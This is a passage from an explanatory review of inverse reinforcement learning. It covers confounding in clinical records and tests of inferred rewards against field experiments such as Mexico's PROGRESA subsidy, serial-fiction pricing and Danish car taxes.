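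Under these assumptions, the answer that people give most often gets the highest reward, even if it is a popular misconception. The reward is again the log policy, now for whole answers instead of single actions. Researchers can avoid this problem by restricting the reward to features that they think matter, such as accuracy or clarity, so that an error can't get a high reward merely for being common. Part of the result that people usually credit to the demonstrations then comes from this restriction. The restriction is also unavoidable in practice, because hardly any long answer appears twice in a collection, so counting answers wouldn't show which ones are more common.

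The next state is known in advance only while a language model is writing, when each step adds a chosen word to the text. When the model talks with a user, the next state also includes the user's reply, which can't be worked out this way. The same applies to the results when the model searches the web or runs a program. A record of long conversations is therefore more like a record of driving in traffic than a record of routes.

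### Different rewards with the same score

Held-out prediction can expose a reward that merely memorised the training trips. It also often reveals wrong assumptions about what drivers care about, because these lead to incorrectly predicted turns. But it cannot distinguish between observationally equivalent rewards, however many trips it uses.

Suppose that one reward function penalises only travel time. A second does the same but also adds 5 units for every move into the city centre and subtracts 5 for every move out. As in the garage example, these changes cancel along the way, so they shift the total reward of every possible route for a given trip by the same amount. Each route therefore has the same probability under both functions, even if its destination never appeared in the training data. Neither Zhao and Liang's test nor 10 million held-out trips in Google Maps could distinguish the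 two functions.

As in the garage, the two functions give the same predictions when an option disappears, such as when a road closes. Their predictions can differ when an action has a new result, such as when a turn that used to lead into the centre now leads around it. They also give different predictions about where people want to go. A planner who used the second function to predict whether shoppers would choose a store in the centre or one in the suburbs would overestimate the attraction of the centre by 5 units.

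The 22 features in the Pittsburgh study can hardly represent such a bonus, because none of them records whether a street is in the centre. Google's model has 360 million parameters, with a separate correction for every move between segments, so it could easily include the bonus. But training starts with travel times and hand-tuned penalties, and penalises large corrections, so it would probably produce something close to the first function. This is a sensible choice for a navigation service, but it comes from how Barnes and colleagues set up the training, and the recorded trips would fit the second function just as well.

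## Hospital records and the problem of unrecorded information

Researchers studying drivers can use a map to see where every turn leads, but those studying doctors have to estimate how a patient would have responded to a different drug. They make that estimate from the same records they use to infer the reward, and those records leave out much of what the doctor saw at the bedside.

Medicine is also the clearest example of a field where algorithms can't safely experiment. Yu, Ren and Dong warn in *Supervised-actor-critic reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (2020) that an algorithm that experimented in intensive care could kill a patient. Algorithms that recommend treatments therefore learn from old records, and their recommendations depend heavily on the reward function they start with, according to *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from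 Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026).

One modest reason to infer a reward function from doctors' decisions is to describe the trade-offs they make. Two hospitals may treat the same cancer differently because one puts more weight on shrinking the tumour and the other on avoiding side effects. A reward function can quantify that difference, but it doesn't show which hospital is right. Doctors with consistent priorities can still harm their patients, for example if they overestimate a drug's effect.

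### Rewards built from predicted outcomes

Bica, Jarrett and colleagues (2021), in *Learning "What-If" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, designed a method for this descriptive purpose. It treats doctors as if they compared what would happen to the patient under each treatment:

1. Train a model on the records to predict a patient's next measurements under each possible treatment, given the whole history of earlier measurements and treatments.
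2. Define the reward of a treatment as a weighted sum of the predicted measurements.
3. Fit the weights to the doctors' choices with Abbeel and Ng's projection method, which O'Briant timed on small grids. The prediction model takes the place of a simulator, and the totals that the method compares are discounted sums of the predicted measurements.

Suppose a patient's tumour volume, on a scale from 0 to 1, would be 0.5 next month with chemotherapy and 0.6 without it. Side effects would be 0.35 with chemotherapy and 0.2 without. If the weights are −0.7 on tumour volume and −0.3 on side effects, the immediate reward is −0.455 for treating and −0.48 for waiting, so treating is better. If the weights are swapped, the rewards are −0.395 and −0.32, so waiting is better.

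Step 1 is the hardest because doctors tend to give stronger treatment to patients who are getting worse, so a simple comparison can make an effective drug look harmful. Bica and colleagues use a neural network to summarise each patient's history while revealing as little as possible about which treatment the doctor chose, which makes patients with different treatments more comparable. This correction works only if the record contains everything that affected both the treatment and the outcome, an assumption known as "no hidden confounders". It also requires coverage, meaning that every treatment had some chance of being chosen in every history.

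Nobody knows the true weights of real doctors, so Bica and colleagues first simulated 10,000 patients and a doctor with known weights. When the doctor's weights were −0.3 on tumour volume and −0.7 on side effects, their method recovered them better than the alternatives over ten training runs. A version that did not correct for the doctor's choices got the order of the weights right, but its estimates varied much more from run to run. A version that used only the latest measurements failed to recover the weights. The full method chose the same treatment as the doctor 81.8 per cent of the time, compared with 77.8 and 62.5 per cent for the other two. The test conditions were favourable, because the simulated doctor's reward had exactly the form that the method assumes and the data included everything the doctor used.

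The real data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from one hospital in Boston. Among 6,631 patients who received antibiotics, temperature had the largest weight, followed by white blood cell count. The method matched 83.4 per cent of the doctors' decisions, compared with 77.5 per cent for the version without the correction.

Fever and a high white cell count are signs of infection, so these weights agree with medical guidelines. But they may reflect what doctors look at rather than what they want. If lowering temperature were the goal, a drug that reduced the fever without treating the infection would be as good as an antibiotic. Bica and colleagues claim only that the reward describes how doctors effectively behave and can help a hospital audit its practice, not that doctors calculate it.

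### The weights in a ventilation study

In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) had the more ambitious aim of inferring doctors' priorities and using them to design better treatment protocols. Their data covered 707 MIMIC-III admissions of ventilated adults who received the sedative propofol, with 566 for training and 141 for testing. At each ten-minute step, the modelled doctor decides whether the patient should be on the ventilator and chooses one of four levels of propofol.

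With guidance from clinicians in Pennsylvania, Yu and colleagues wrote a reward with seven parts. They first tried Abbeel and Ng's method to find the weights, but it did not converge, which they attributed to features that depended on how long each patient stayed. Bayesian IRL gave these weights, which add up to 1:

| Part of the reward | Weight |
|---|---|
| Vital signs within the normal range | 0.26 |
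| Sharp changes in vital signs | 0.06 |
| Coming off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| Staying off the ventilator | 0.12 |
| Being off the ventilator with unsuitable oxygen readings or settings | 0.08 |
| Staying on the ventilator | 0.28 |
| Going back on the ventilator | 0.02 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors prioritise stable vital signs and limiting time on the ventilator, but the evidence is weak. The inferred weights matched 53.9 per cent of the doctors' combined decisions in the test set, while seven equal weights matched 53.5 per cent. Nearly all the errors concerned the sedative, since both sets of weights matched the doctors' ventilator decisions more than 99 per cent of the time. Three sets of random weights matched only 14 to 24 per cent, so the record rules out some priorities. But if replacing inferred weights of 0.28 and 0.02 with 0.14 each barely changes the predicted decisions,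 the record contains little information about either weight.

Even the sign of the largest weight is unclear. Yu and colleagues describe it as the penalty for each additional hour on the ventilator, but their formula adds this term to the reward instead of subtracting it. They also excluded patients who died in hospital, so the weights can't show how doctors balance time on a ventilator against the risk of death.

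There are few other studies to compare. *State of the Art of Machine Learning–Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a literature review, found six papers on treatment decisions in intensive care, two of which used IRL. Five of the six used MIMIC data, so most of this research draws on one hospital's records.

### How a missing sign can look like caution

Neither study can rule out that the doctors acted on something absent from the data. An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 200 patients on ventilators have identical records, and a doctor has to decide whether to remove each patient's breathing tube today or wait. Half are breathing calmly and half are visibly struggling. The doctor sees this, but nobody writes it down. If she removes the tube, 10 per cent of the calm patients and 60 per cent of the struggling ones will need it back. She removes it from 90 of the calm patients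 and 10 of the struggling ones.

Let waiting be worth 0, a successful removal g and a failed one −l. By the softmax choice rule, the doctor's log odds of removing the tube are 2.20 for calm patients and −2.20 for struggling ones, so

0.9g − 0.1l = 2.20

0.4g − 0.6l = −2.20

The solution is g ≈ 3.08 and l ≈ 5.71. To this doctor, a failure is about 1.9 times as bad as a success is good.

A researcher who has only the record sees 200 identical patients, 100 removals and 15 failures. The doctor seems to be indifferent between removing the tube and waiting, so the expected gain and loss must balance:

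0.85g = 0.15l

This makes a failure about 5.7 times as bad as a success is good, three times the true ratio. The doctor was careful with patients who were struggling, but in the calculation this appears as a general preference for caution. Records of 200,000 such patients would give the same answer.

The error comes from the failure rate. If the doctor removed the tube from all 200 patients, 70 removals would fail, or 35 per cent. The recorded rate is only 15 per cent because she mostly chose patients who were likely to do well. The correct rate would give the correct ratio here, but only because the numbers in the example are symmetrical. Bica and colleagues' prediction model would have the same error, since it can't adjust for a sign missing from the data.

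The preference shocks in DDC models don't solve this problem, because the models assume that a shock has no effect on what happens next and is unrelated to the next period's shock. Distress violates both assumptions, since it makes failure more likely and a patient who is struggling today is often still struggling tomorrow.

### What a causal graph can repair

*Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows when an imitator can do as well as the expert despite such gaps. The method requires a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables affect which others. A two-headed arrow means that two variables share an unrecorded cause. Researchers have to draw the graph largely from their knowledge of the setting, because the same record can fit several graphs.

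In one of their examples, a drone films traffic from above. An expert driver accelerates exactly when she hears a horn, which is always the right choice and earns a reward of 1. The drone does not record the horn, and the visible traffic gives no clue about it. Since the expert earns 1 in all traffic conditions, both when she accelerates and when she doesn't, standard IRL infers a constant reward, under which every action is equally good. But any policy based only on the visible traffic earns 0.5 on average. Even a perfect expert's behaviour can therefore be a poor guide for a learner who lacks some of the expert's information.

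Ruan and colleagues' main condition, the minimal sequential backdoor criterion, applies to the recorded variables that the imitator uses for each decision. It requires that, once these variables are known, no common cause still links the action to the reward, unless the action has no effect on the reward. The imitator must also leave out any variable not needed to meet this requirement. In the ventilator example, the criterion would hold if the doctor learned about distress only through a score a nurse recorded, because the score would then contain everything about distress that influenced the decision. Without such a score, distress still links the decision to the outcome and the criterion fails.

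When the criterion holds, researchers can write the average reward of any policy π that uses the chosen variables as

Σ r(s,a) ρ(s,a)

The sum runs over all combinations of the chosen variables s and actions a. Here r(s,a) is the average reward for a combination, and ρ(s,a) is how often π produces it. Researchers can calculate ρ from the record and the graph, so only r is unknown. The rest of the calculation is a game in which one player chooses the r that most favours the expert over the imitator, and the other chooses the policy that minimises the expert's advantage. If that advantage is zero or less, the imitator does at least as well as the expert under every reward the researchers considered possible. Ruan and colleagues extend the result to some cases where the criterion fails, such as when the action affects the reward only through a recorded intermediate step.

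In simulations, methods that used every available variable did worse than methods that left some out. In a problem with two decisions, the expert's average reward was 0.45. Standard IRL and behavioural cloning, which used all the variables, averaged 0.25 and 0.24. Behavioural cloning with variables chosen from the graph averaged 0.45. The causal version of IRL averaged 0.80, because Ruan and colleagues also gave it the information that higher values of the actions bring higher rewards.

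One test used real highway speeds but an invented reward and hidden variable. The expert earned 0.48, standard IRL 0.38, and causal IRL 0.49, or 0.62 with extra information about the reward. The causal graph brought the imitator up to the expert's level, and the rest of the gain came from assumptions about the reward. None of the tests used medical data. The guarantee covers only the imitator's performance, so the method is better suited to matching doctors' results than to describing their priorities.

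### Estimating how much is missing

A hospital that can't draw a reliable graph may still want to know how much its records leave out. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the doctors' decisions were nearly optimal and looks for the smallest amount of unrecorded information needed for that to be true.

Benac and colleagues give the example of doctors who choose treatment A for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for the rest. If the record omits blood pressure, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) may infer that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. It is equally possible that every decision was right. Which explanation is more plausible depends on whether one trusts the record or the doctors more, and Benac and colleagues choose to trust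 the doctors.

They can't measure the missing information directly, because an unknown variable has no fixed scale. If its effect on the reward were 100 times larger, the variable itself could be 100 times smaller and explain the same decisions. They therefore measure how much each patient's reward function would have to change:

1. Fit one reward function to all the patients, using only the recorded information. Without known transition probabilities, the algorithm can't solve the decision problem exactly, so on recorded transitions it penalises the Bellman error, which is the gap between a choice value and the immediate reward plus discounted future value that it should equal.
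2. Freeze this reward function and choose a set of points μₖ among the recorded states.
3. Give each patient an adjustment zₖ(a) for every point and action. It changes the reward for that action when the patient's state is near the point, and its effect fades with distance.
4. Find the adjustments that make the recorded decisions likely, with a penalty on their size. A further penalty keeps the choice values for a patient without adjustments close to those from step 1, so that any improvement has to come from the adjustments.
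5. Add up the absolute sizes of each patient's adjustments and average the totals over patients.

The reward for a particular patient is then

r(s,a) + Σₖ exp(−‖s − μₖ‖² / 2σ²) zₖ(a)

where σ controls how quickly the effect fades. Each adjustment counts once per patient, no matter how many decisions it affects.

Benac and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of data. In the navigation tasks, an agent moves through a square and turns left or right according to hidden instructions. In the cancer simulator, a doctor decides every month for 30 months whether to give chemotherapy for a brain tumour. The hospital data cover 1,684 intensive-care admissions with low blood pressure, in which doctors gave fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither. The table shows the percentage of decisions matched with and without the adjustments. The navigation percentages include only decisions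 in the areas where the hidden instructions matter.

| Data | Information available to the algorithm | Without adjustments | With adjustments | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one hidden turn | Position | 67.9 | 99.6 | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two turns with one shared instruction | Position | 59.6 | 98.4 | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two turns with separate instructions | Position | 59.4 | 97.1 | 2.7 |
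| Cancer simulator | All but one measurement | 93.7 | 97.7 | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator | Time and two measurements | 91.7 | 97.2 | 0.91 |
| Cancer simulator | Time only | 87.9 | 96.3 | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded measurements | 63.2 | 89.4 | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2 | 90.7 | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8 | 90.2 | 13.66 |

The average size of the adjustments changes as a measure of missing information should. In the navigation tasks, it more than doubles when there are two separate instructions instead of one, but not when one instruction controls two turns. In the hospital data, adding measurements that carry little information about treatment hardly changes the size, while adding all the measurements cuts it by more than half. The timing of the adjustments could also help a hospital decide when to record more. In the cancer simulation,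 when the algorithm was given only the month, the largest adjustments were near months 3, 9 and 22, where ordinary IRL made most of its mistakes.

The high match rates are weaker evidence because the algorithm fits the adjustments to the same decisions used to calculate those rates. They do not show that it could predict a new patient's treatment. In the hospital data, each patient has 120 adjustments (four actions at each of 30 points) but an average of only about 60 recorded decisions, although the penalty keeps many of the adjustments small.

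The remaining size of 5.63 for intensive care is also hard to interpret. Some of it may reflect what doctors saw at the bedside, but some may come from mistakes, disagreements between doctors or a poor fit of the first reward function. The method treats all of these as missing information because it assumes that the doctors were right. In the ventilator example, the doctor left the tube in ten patients who were breathing calmly, and the method would tend to attribute these decisions to a hidden sign that did not exist. The method also can't recover the missing information, though the doctors might be able to supply it if they still remember.

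### Old outcomes and new practice

Researchers often test a proposed treatment policy by estimating how earlier patients would have fared under it. The review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in acute respiratory distress syndrome management* describes EZ-Vent, a reinforcement learning system for ventilator settings that Liu and colleagues trained on records of more than 26,000 ventilated cases. The evidence that it would help patients comes from a retrospective simulation on held-out records. Held-out records come from the same doctors and usually lack the same information, so testing on them can repeat the error that the missing information caused in training.

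In the ventilator example, a planner who knew the doctor's true reward could still make patients worse off. Relying on the recorded failure rate of 15 per cent, the planner would value each removal at about 1.8 and recommend it for all 200 patients. The planner would expect 30 failures, but there would be 70. By the doctor's own values, her practice is worth about 0.88 per patient, leaving out the shocks, and the planner's rule is worth zero.

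Researchers therefore can't use the records to show that a new policy would be better, or use a reward inferred from them to show that the old one was right. Supporting either claim requires outcomes from a change in practice that did not depend on what doctors saw in each patient. If the hospital removed the tubes of a randomly chosen group of these patients, about 35 per cent of the removals would fail, and the researchers would learn that their estimate of 15 per cent was too low.

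## Predictions checked against field experiments

Few hospitals would remove breathing tubes at random to help someone infer a reward function. But governments and companies sometimes change the rules for some people and not for others, for reasons of their own. Researchers can then test an inferred reward without running an experiment themselves:

1. Estimate the reward function only from people who made their decisions under the old rule.
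2. Put the new rule into the model and calculate what people would do.
3. Compare the answer with what people did where the rule changed, using those whose rule stayed the same as a control group.

If a lottery decides who gets the new rule, the two groups otherwise differ only by chance, so the gap in their average outcomes measures the rule's effect.

Predicting the results of a field experiment is a harder test than predicting held-out decisions. Held-out taxi trips take place on the same streets as the training trips, so a policy that only copies the drivers' behaviour can predict them too. But that policy predicts that drivers will behave the same under a new rule, so it fails whenever the rule has an effect. The test also guards against revising a model until it fits the data, which Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, describe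 as common among economists. A good fit to the same data is then weak evidence that the model is right.

Even so, a correct forecast doesn't show which of the observationally equivalent rewards is true, because they all predict the same response to a payment for an action, as with the bonus for replacing engines. A correct forecast supports the model's conversion of money into reward and its assumptions about the shocks, but not its choice of anchor action.

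### Mexico's school subsidy

In 1997 the Mexican government began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families if their children attended school on at least 85 per cent of days. The payments were highest for grades 7 to 9 and slightly higher for girls. Families received an average of 55 dollars a month, about a quarter of their income, and more than three-quarters of the payment was for schooling. To allow an evaluation, the programme randomly assigned 320 villages to take part and 186 to serve as controls. Payments started in autumn 1998.

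Todd and Wolpin studied landless families, 1,362 in control villages and 1,949 in treatment villages. They estimated their model from both groups' decisions in 1997 and the control families' decisions in 1998. They left out the treatment families' decisions in 1998, when those families could receive the subsidy. The published version, *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Wolpin and Todd, 2006), has the same design.

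In the model, a married couple decides each year whether to have another child and what each child aged 6 to 15 will do. Children can go to school, stay at home or, from the age of 12, work for pay. Parents value consumption, the number of children, and their children's schooling and time at home. A couple with three children between 12 and 15 has 2 × 3³ = 54 options a year. The model also includes three types of family with permanently different preferences and earning power, so it can represent some of the lasting hidden differences that the basic shock model rules out.

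Schooling was free, so the record contained no variation in its price. But a child who goes to school gives up a wage, and wages differ between families. Todd and Wolpin explain how this helps with a simplified family that has one child and looks only one year ahead. Suppose that schooling is worth α + ε pesos to the parents, where ε is a normally distributed shock with standard deviation σ. If the child could earn w, the parents choose school when α + ε exceeds w. The share of children in school is then

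Φ((α − w)/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A subsidy of b pesos changes the share to

Φ((α + b − w)/σ)

A subsidy of b pesos therefore has the same effect as lowering the wage by b pesos. Suppose that half the children attend school in a village where they could earn 9,000 pesos a year, and 70 per cent attend in a village where they could earn 6,000. Then α is 9,000 and σ is about 5,700. A subsidy of 3,000 pesos should raise attendance in the first village to 70 per cent, and one of 1,500 should raise it to about 60 per cent.

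This calculation assumes that parents in the two villages value schooling equally and value a peso of subsidy as much as a peso of the child's wages. In the full model, Todd and Wolpin assume that distance from a city affects what children can earn but not how much their parents value schooling. They also had to infer most of the wage offers, because only about 8 per cent of children aged 12 to 15 worked for pay. They estimate the average offer at about a third of the average wage of the children who did work.

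### Predicted and observed attendance

The model predicted that the subsidy would raise attendance by 10.1 percentage points among girls aged 12 to 15 in the villages that later received the programme. The experiment gave estimates from 7.9 to 10.3 points, depending on whether the comparison was between villages, between years or both. The model predicted a similar rise for boys, but the experimental estimates were smaller and mostly not significantly different from zero. In the full sample, which included families with land, the programme affected boys about as much as girls, so chance may explain part of the discrepancy.

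Todd and Wolpin also compared predicted and observed attendance rates in the subsidised villages in 1998. For ages 12 to 15, the two rates were within one percentage point of each other, at about 75 per cent for girls and 77 per cent for boys. The table gives the rates for narrower age groups, in per cent.

| Group | Predicted attendance | Observed attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Girls aged 6 to 11 | 97.1 | 98.7 |
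| Boys aged 6 to 11 | 97.1 | 98.5 |
| Girls aged 12 to 13 | 85.7 | 86.9 |
| Boys aged 12 to 13 | 87.6 | 89.4 |
| Girls aged 14 to 15 | 51.3 | 57.3 |
| Boys aged 14 to 15 | 65.6 | 61.2 |

The working paper's figures for the older girls are inconsistent. If the predictions were 1.2 points too low at ages 12 to 13 and 6.0 points too low at ages 14 to 15, the error for both age groups together can't be as small as the half point the paper reports. Perhaps the samples differed slightly.

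The samples were also small, with 223 girls and 262 boys aged 12 to 15. An attendance rate of 75 per cent in a group of this size has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, or more if children from the same village tend to behave alike. Even a perfect model would come within one point of the observed rate only about a quarter of the time, so the close match is partly luck. The error of 6 points for girls aged 14 to 15 is only about one standard error, because there were just 78 of them.

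The size of the predicted effect also depends on the baseline. Todd and Wolpin subtracted the actual attendance rate without the subsidy from the predicted rate with it. For children aged 12 to 15 without the subsidy, the model's predicted attendance rates tended to be a few percentage points too low, so subtracting those instead would generally make the predicted effect larger.

The model's largest errors were for children who were behind for their age but had finished grade 6, the last year of primary school. It overpredicted their attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys, although the experimental estimates for these small groups were imprecise. This group matters a great deal to the programme because many children leave school after grade 6. Among those aged 15 or 16 in 1997, 39 per cent of the girls and 32 per cent of the boys had completed exactly six grades.

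The experiment measured the effect of the whole programme, including nutritional supplements and some cash without a schooling condition, while the model predicted only the effect of the school payments. Todd and Wolpin kept the subsidised families' decisions out of the estimation, but the programme's effect on enrolment was already known from a study Todd co-authored in 2000.

Overall, the model predicted well for girls and less well for boys. Todd and Wolpin then used it to compare untried programmes. They predicted that, without any subsidy, girls would complete an average of 6.29 years of school and boys 6.42. The actual subsidy would add 0.54 years for both if it were available throughout the parents' marriage. Stopping the payments for grades 3 to 5 and raising the rest by 43 per cent would cost the same and increase the gain by about a quarter. An unconditional grant of 5,000 pesos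 a year would produce only about a fifth of the original gain, at roughly ten times the cost.

The experiment used the same payment schedule in every village, so it did not test these alternatives. The forecast for the redesigned subsidy depends partly on how parents share money among their children, because payments for a younger child can help keep an older one in school. In the simulations, stopping the early payments without raising the others did not affect schooling in one-child families, but it removed 29 per cent of the subsidy's gain in families with four children. The experiment provides little direct evidence about how parents share the money.

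### Using the experiment in estimation

Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (*Education Choices in Mexico*, 2009) used data from both groups of villages to estimate their model instead of reserving the subsidised families for a test. According to Todd and Wolpin, who describe an earlier version from 2001, the model allows a peso of subsidy to affect schooling differently from a peso of a child's wages. Todd and Wolpin had to rule out such a difference in order to forecast the subsidy's effect from wages, because none of the families in their estimation data had received a subsidy.

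The restriction could fail if, for example, parents spend a government payment differently from money their child earns. In the example with two villages, suppose that a peso of subsidy affects attendance as much as 1.5 pesos of wages. A subsidy of 1,500 pesos would then raise attendance to about 65 per cent instead of 60. Researchers could detect this difference in data from the subsidised villages, but not in data from before the programme.

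With this extra flexibility, researchers use the subsidised families to estimate how people respond to the subsidy, so a good fit to those families is no longer an independent test. Todd and Wolpin's accurate forecast for girls suggests that treating wages and subsidies alike was a reasonable approximation in their case. The forecast for boys was too high, which might mean that a peso of subsidy counted for less than a peso of a boy's wages, but the results are too imprecise to tell.

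Attanasio and colleagues also considered whether families in the control villages expected to join the programme later. If so, some might have kept their children in school in anticipation, and the experiment would underestimate the programme's effect. Models with and without anticipation each fitted some schooling patterns better. Todd and Wolpin found no strong evidence of anticipation, since their model fitted about equally well before and after the payments began elsewhere.

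### Paying for the next episode

Companies also want to predict how people will respond to new rules. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) studied a platform that publishes fiction in episodes, where readers can pay for the next episode, wait for free access or stop reading. Lee's *Selected Abstracts* describes the data as 15 months of detailed reading and payment records.

The state includes the text of the chapter. There is no practical way to list every possible chapter or to estimate the probability that one chapter will follow another. Lee and colleagues therefore used neural networks to represent the text and estimated the reward with adversarial IRL, as in the study of Shanghai taxis. The network that separates recorded decisions from simulated ones uses the score

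r(s,a) + βh(s′) − h(s),

where h is a function that it learns along with the reward. When the simulated decisions match the recorded ones, this score should equal log π(a|s).

Stopping is the anchor action, with no reward and no future value, so its score is just −h(s). This gives

h(s) = −log π(stop|s)

This is the state value V(s). If 5 per cent of readers stop after an episode, V(s) is about 3.0, and if 20 per cent stop, it is about 1.6.

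These values separate the enjoyment of the next episode from the wish to see what happens later. Suppose that readers can only continue or stop, that β = 0.9 and that 5 per cent stop after the current episode. If 20 per cent stop after the next one, the reward for reading that episode is

log 0.95 + 3.00 − 0.9 × 1.61 ≈ 1.50

If only 5 per cent stop after the next episode, the reward is about 0.25. The same share of readers continues in both cases, but in the second case they continue mostly for the later episodes.

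The anchor is plausible when readers leave for good, but a reader who returns a month later has not taken the option that the model describes. The anchor also requires stopping to have the same reward after every episode, and a reader who abandons a story at a tense moment may feel worse than one who leaves at a natural break.

Lee and colleagues also let rewards differ between groups of readers. Their method alternates between assigning readers to groups and estimating a reward for each group. Two groups, one that mostly pays to continue and one that mostly waits, accounted for most of the reading and nearly all the purchases.

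According to Rawat and Rust, the study predicts that free access can help the readers most willing to pay get through weaker episodes and so buy more later. It also predicts that the platform would earn more by charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free. The study's abstract doesn't give the size of these gains or report any experimental check on them.

A second study in *Selected Abstracts*, by Lee, Vineet Kumar and K. Sudhir, suggests a way to check such predictions. A fiction platform in the United States shortened its waiting times by different amounts, and the researchers compared the effects across 10,000 series and over a million users. Shorter waits increased reading substantially. Moderate cuts could raise revenue, while drastic cuts could reduce paid reading, except in some series whose episodes led strongly into one another.

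The second result broadly agrees with another prediction of the structural study, that delays can shift readers towards paying. But this doesn't test the inferred rewards, because the abstract doesn't compare the observed changes with the earlier model's forecasts. The waiting times were also not randomly assigned, so the estimates depend on how well the researchers matched series and readers.

The documentation for a software version of the estimator, econirl's *AIRL-Het*, reports a test with two groups of simulated readers, 61 states and known rewards. The test measured regret, the value lost by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one. The largest regret for either group was 0.007 when an option disappeared, 0.015 when a reward changed and 0.119 when the transition probabilities changed. Predictions about new prices may therefore be safer than predictions about new waiting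 times, which change the transition probabilities. The software provides no standard errors for the rewards, so it would be hard to tell whether an error in a field test was larger than chance could explain.

### Danish car taxes

*Equilibrium Trade in Automobiles* (Gillingham, Iskhakov and colleagues, 2022) used a much larger record of nearly 39 million observations of changes in car ownership in Denmark. The model covers the whole car market, because a tax on new cars also affects the prices of used ones and therefore when people trade their cars. It predicted that Denmark could increase total tax revenue by reducing the registration tax on new cars.

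*Equilibrium Trade in Automobiles* predicts that if Denmark also raised the fuel tax, people would own more and newer cars but drive less. This unusual combination would make a useful test because a general rise in prosperity would probably increase both ownership and driving.

The Danish tax had varied so little that even 39 million observations contain little direct evidence about how Danes would respond to a different one. The predicted response comes from the preferences in the model, much as the predicted response to the Mexican subsidy came from the value that parents placed on their children's wages. Rawat and Rust's account of the Danish study, which Rust co-authored, cites no later tax change that tested the predictions.

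A national tax reform would be harder to use as a test than PROGRESA, because it would affect all Danish car owners at once and leave no control group. Researchers would have to separate its effects from those of changes in fuel prices, incomes and the cars on sale. They could put the actual fuel prices, incomes and available cars into the model and compare its forecast with what people did, but a forecast error could come from any part of the model, not only the inferred preferences.

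### Forecasts that missed

Keane and Wolpin (1997) inferred the preferences of young American men from their choices between the ages of 16 and 26, then forecast occupational choices at ages 27 to 44 for the same men and for others born around the same time. Todd and Wolpin report in a footnote that this structural model predicted white-collar employment better than a statistical model without inferred preferences, but predicted blue-collar employment worse. A version that assumed the men ignored the future produced implausible forecasts of both occupations and wages.

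This test was not an experiment, and Todd and Wolpin consider it fairly weak because occupations change strongly with age, so a model that captures the age trend can forecast well for that reason alone. The failure with blue-collar work is still informative, because the structural model's additional assumption that the men were pursuing goals did not improve the forecasts for these jobs.

In an older test, a structural model predicted retirements better than a standard statistical model. In 1982, a company with a pension plan that encouraged employees to stay until 55 offered a bonus to those over 55 who retired. Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and David Wise (1992) estimated both models from earlier retirements and used them to forecast the response to the bonus. The test covered only one firm and one change in its pension rules.

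Todd and Wolpin described such out-of-sample checks as "sparse" in 2003. A direct test needs a suitable model, detailed records and a change in the rules that affects some of the people in those records. Researchers may also be more likely to publish successes than failures. If a forecast misses, they can revise the model and try again, but the data they set aside have then helped choose the model and are no longer an independent test.

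Small samples make selective publication more of a problem. In a group the size of the older girls in Mexico, a model that is wrong by 4 percentage points would come within one point of the observed attendance rate about one time in nine. If several teams tried such models and only the closest forecast appeared in a journal, its success would be largely due to chance. Publishing forecasts before anyone knows the outcome would prevent this. The predictions for Danish taxes and serial fiction are already public, so a future change in either market could test them more fairly, as long as researchers do not revise the models first.

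## Comparisons across environments and experts

Researchers who can't change an expert's environment may be able to use variation that already exists. A bus company may run different engines at different depots, or a manager may stay in the job when the supplier changes. If the reward function is the same throughout, behaviour in each environment can rule out some of the reward functions that fit behaviour in the others.

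In the garage example, the flat-price and trade-in rewards fit the manager's record equally well, but they predict replacement rates of 64 and 78 per cent for worn engines if engines stay new half the time. Suppose the company has a second depot that already uses these durable engines. With 100 recorded decisions on worn engines there, a rate of 64 per cent has a standard error of 4.8 percentage points, so the two predictions are about 2.8 standard errors apart. The second depot's record would then be good evidence for one reward over the other, provided that the first depot's rates are accurate and both managers want the same things.

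The record can separate the two rewards only if it contains differences in what actions lead to or in how far ahead the experts look. A second depot that differed only in paying a bonus for replacements, or in forbidding some of them, would not help, because both rewards predict the same response to either change.

With records from many depots, researchers might not need a reward function. Rawat and Rust note that a purely statistical model can predict the effects of some policies if past policies varied enough. If the share of time that engines stayed new ranged from 0 to 60 per cent across twenty depots, a curve fitted to the depots' replacement rates would forecast the rate at 50 per cent. A reward function is more useful when there are only two or three environments, or when the new one lies outside the recorded range.

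### When researchers choose the environments

A researcher with complete control would need surprisingly few environments. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered an exactly optimal expert whose reward depends only on the state. Their researcher can decide where every action leads and sees the expert's whole policy each time. The method has two stages:

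1. Pair up the states and let the expert either stay in one state of a pair forever or move to the other. The choice shows which of the two is better. All the pairs fit into one environment, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. In every other state, let the expert either stay or accept a gamble between the best and the worst state. Adjust the odds, separately for each state, until the expert is nearly indifferent.

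If the expert is indifferent between a state and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, that state's reward lies 70 per cent of the way from the worst to the best. With 100 states, the two stage-one searches take about 7 environments each, and 7 more are enough to locate every reward to within 1 per cent of the range, for a total of about 21. The scale and overall level of the reward remain unknown, but neither affects what an optimal expert does in any environment.

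Most researchers could not build such environments, so Amin and Singh also tested weaker control, in which the researcher can only make mazes by putting up walls in a grid of 100 cells. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even the best of many estimates from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 in at least one cell.

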